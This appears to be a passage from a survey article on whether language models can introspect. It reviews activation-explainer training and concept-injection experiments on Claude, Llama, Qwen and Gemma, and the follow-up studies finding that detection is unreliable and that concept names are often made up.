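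- How does the answer change if researchers replace some of the model's activity with activity from another sentence? A model completing "Paris is the capital of" might answer "Italy" if it receives activity from a sentence about Rome.
- How does the answer change if researchers delete a hint from a multiple-choice question?

The researchers found the correct answers with existing methods and used those answers for training and scoring. For questions about features, they inserted the feature's pattern of activity into the explainer's input as if it were a word. A judge model rated how well the explainer's description matched a reference description. In a second test, a simulator model used the description to predict how active the pattern would be at each word of a text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

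The table gives results with Llama 3.1 8B as the target and all scores multiplied by 100. The last column shows results for complete snapshots of the target's activity, which the explainers had not seen in training.

| Explainer | New features, judge's rating | Complete snapshots, simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
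| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained translation step | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained translation step | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained itself better than Qwen or a Llama model almost nine times its size could explain it, but the older Llama 3 8B explained it equally well. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better the more their internal activity resembled the target's. The largest model needed an extra step to translate the target's activity into its own format, and its scores improved greatly when the researchers trained this step in advance. Outside models therefore struggled partly because the target's activity was in an unfamiliar format.

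Similarity also made learning faster. With 0.8 percent of the training data, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71 to 89 percent of its final scores, compared with 24 to 66 percent for Qwen.

For the other two kinds of questions, the main experiments used Qwen 3 8B as the target. After training, Qwen predicted the effect of replacing its activity exactly right 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 54.1 percent for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same answers. For deleted hints, the figures were 83.4 and 58.1 percent. The experiments included no close relative of Qwen, so similarity could explain this advantage as well. Qwen could also have predicted how it would answer without the hint by silently answering the question.

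Before training, Qwen was exactly right 5.0 percent of the time about replaced activity and 8.9 percent of the time about deleted hints. In 8.6 percent of cases, it predicted that deleting the hint would change its answer, but the answer changed in about half. So the model had to learn this kind of self-report. As in the study by Karvonen and colleagues, it learned to describe itself as it was before training.

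Describing a feature in this way also differs from noticing one's own state, because the researchers give the model a pattern to interpret. Lindsey thinks similar methods use a model's access to its internal states without making the model aware that it is analyzing them.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's own experiments concern activity that is present while the model answers. To find a pattern for "bread", he recorded a model's activity as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added this difference to the model's activity in a different conversation:

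new activity = old activity + strength × (activity for "bread" − average activity)

If activity consisted of just two numbers, (5, 1) for bread and (2, 1) on average, the difference would be (3, 0), and an injection at strength 2 would add (6, 0).

The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because an injection also makes the model more likely to write the word. In one trial, a model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and then reversed its answer, but it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

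Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed injected concepts at best about 20 percent of the time. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model noticed random patterns much less often than concepts, detecting only 9 of 100 even at four times the usual strength.

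Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and stresses that failures are the norm. Models never encounter injected concepts in training or normal use, so it is unclear how the results apply to ordinary conversations. Models also added details that he could not verify and they may have made up, such as how intense the thought felt. He thinks several narrow and fairly shallow mechanisms could explain his results. His definition of introspection also requires that the model represent its state as its own, which he did not directly show.

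### Noticing a change without knowing what changed

Other researchers soon tried the experiment on open models, whose internal activity anyone can alter. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 3.6 to 53.9 percent of coherent responses, and Llama 3.1 405B in 4.3 to 31.7 percent. Neither gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 and 50 control trials, so the true false-alarm rates could still be a few percent.

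The models were much worse at naming the concept. Qwen made 4,733 specific wrong guesses, and 74.8 percent of them were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". If the models had partly recognized the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. Even a correct name may not show recognition, because an injection that continues during the answer pushes the model towards the word. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the answer began, the models named the concept correctly much less often.

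An injection can also make a model agree with strange suggestions. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so of itself. At one layer where it was clearly more likely to say so of itself, it still claimed in 29 percent of responses to feel as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made this claim, so a tendency to agree doesn't explain all of its success at that layer.

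In the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, this tendency to say yes explained all of the apparent detection. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found settings at which the model appeared to detect injections with 97.3 percent accuracy. But the injections shifted its answers towards "yes" by the same amount when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model could still tell which of ten sentences had received an injection, with up to 88 percent accuracy when chance was 10 percent. The tendency can't explain this, so the model evidently had some information about where the injection was. It lost this ability when the injection came after the first few layers.

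Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection from other unusual conditions. On some trials, they injected nothing and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had seemed to reproduce Lindsey's results, often reported these trials as injections. Even when "manipulated by the prompt" was a possible answer, they could not reliably tell the two kinds of trials apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting oddness in general. This weakens the claim that the reports are specifically about the model's internal states, but it doesn't undo the evidence of privileged access, since an observer who reads only the prompt can't detect an injection.

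### Detection that models don't report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. Some features respond to injections in many directions and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "No". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models can detect an injection without identifying the concept.

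The ability seems to come from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection in 42.3 percent of trials that had none, about as often as in trials that had one. Post-training may also suppress some correct reports. When the researchers removed a pattern of activity involved in refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent.

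The wording of the prompt can make nearly as much difference. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. The model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.3 percent. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could detect an injection, this rose to 39.9 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8 percent. But the same document reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, so it does not bring out the ability in every model.

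Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the model could identify some of the nine injected concepts when choosing among them. It identified programming almost every time but never cats or bread. They take this as evidence that the model also has information about what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald object that an earlier injection could make the model more likely to choose a concept even if it had not recognized that concept.

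Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no ability to report changes to internal activity in eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. The models' reports would distinguish an altered run from an unaltered one 50.07 percent of the time, when chance is 50 percent. Yet a simple classifier that read the internal activity of two of the models detected the change with 75.0 and 95.8 percent accuracy. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned to report such changes was almost perfect, even for patterns it had not seen in training. The information was therefore present, but the untrained models did not report it. These models are smaller than most that succeeded elsewhere, so the result doesn't contradict the findings for larger ones.

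### From noticing to explaining

In the successful experiments, researchers named the five attributes, pointed out the hint, or explained that someone might have injected a thought. A user who asks why a model gave an answer usually can't give it this kind of guidance. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", an injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had recognized the injected concept.

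A model can also have information about a state without knowing what the state caused. In another experiment, which comes close to an ordinary request for an explanation, Lindsey asked Claude to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident, unlike the people who accepted a swapped photograph.

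But if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, the model was more likely to say that it had meant the word. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread after the reply, did not have the same effect. The model's answer about its intention therefore depended on its earlier internal activity, which a reader of the conversation could not have seen. The model then explained why the word had come to mind. For "bread", it gave a strange reason and took it back, but in another case it confidently gave a more plausible one. Neither reason could have been the real one, since the concept was there only because Lindsey had injected it.
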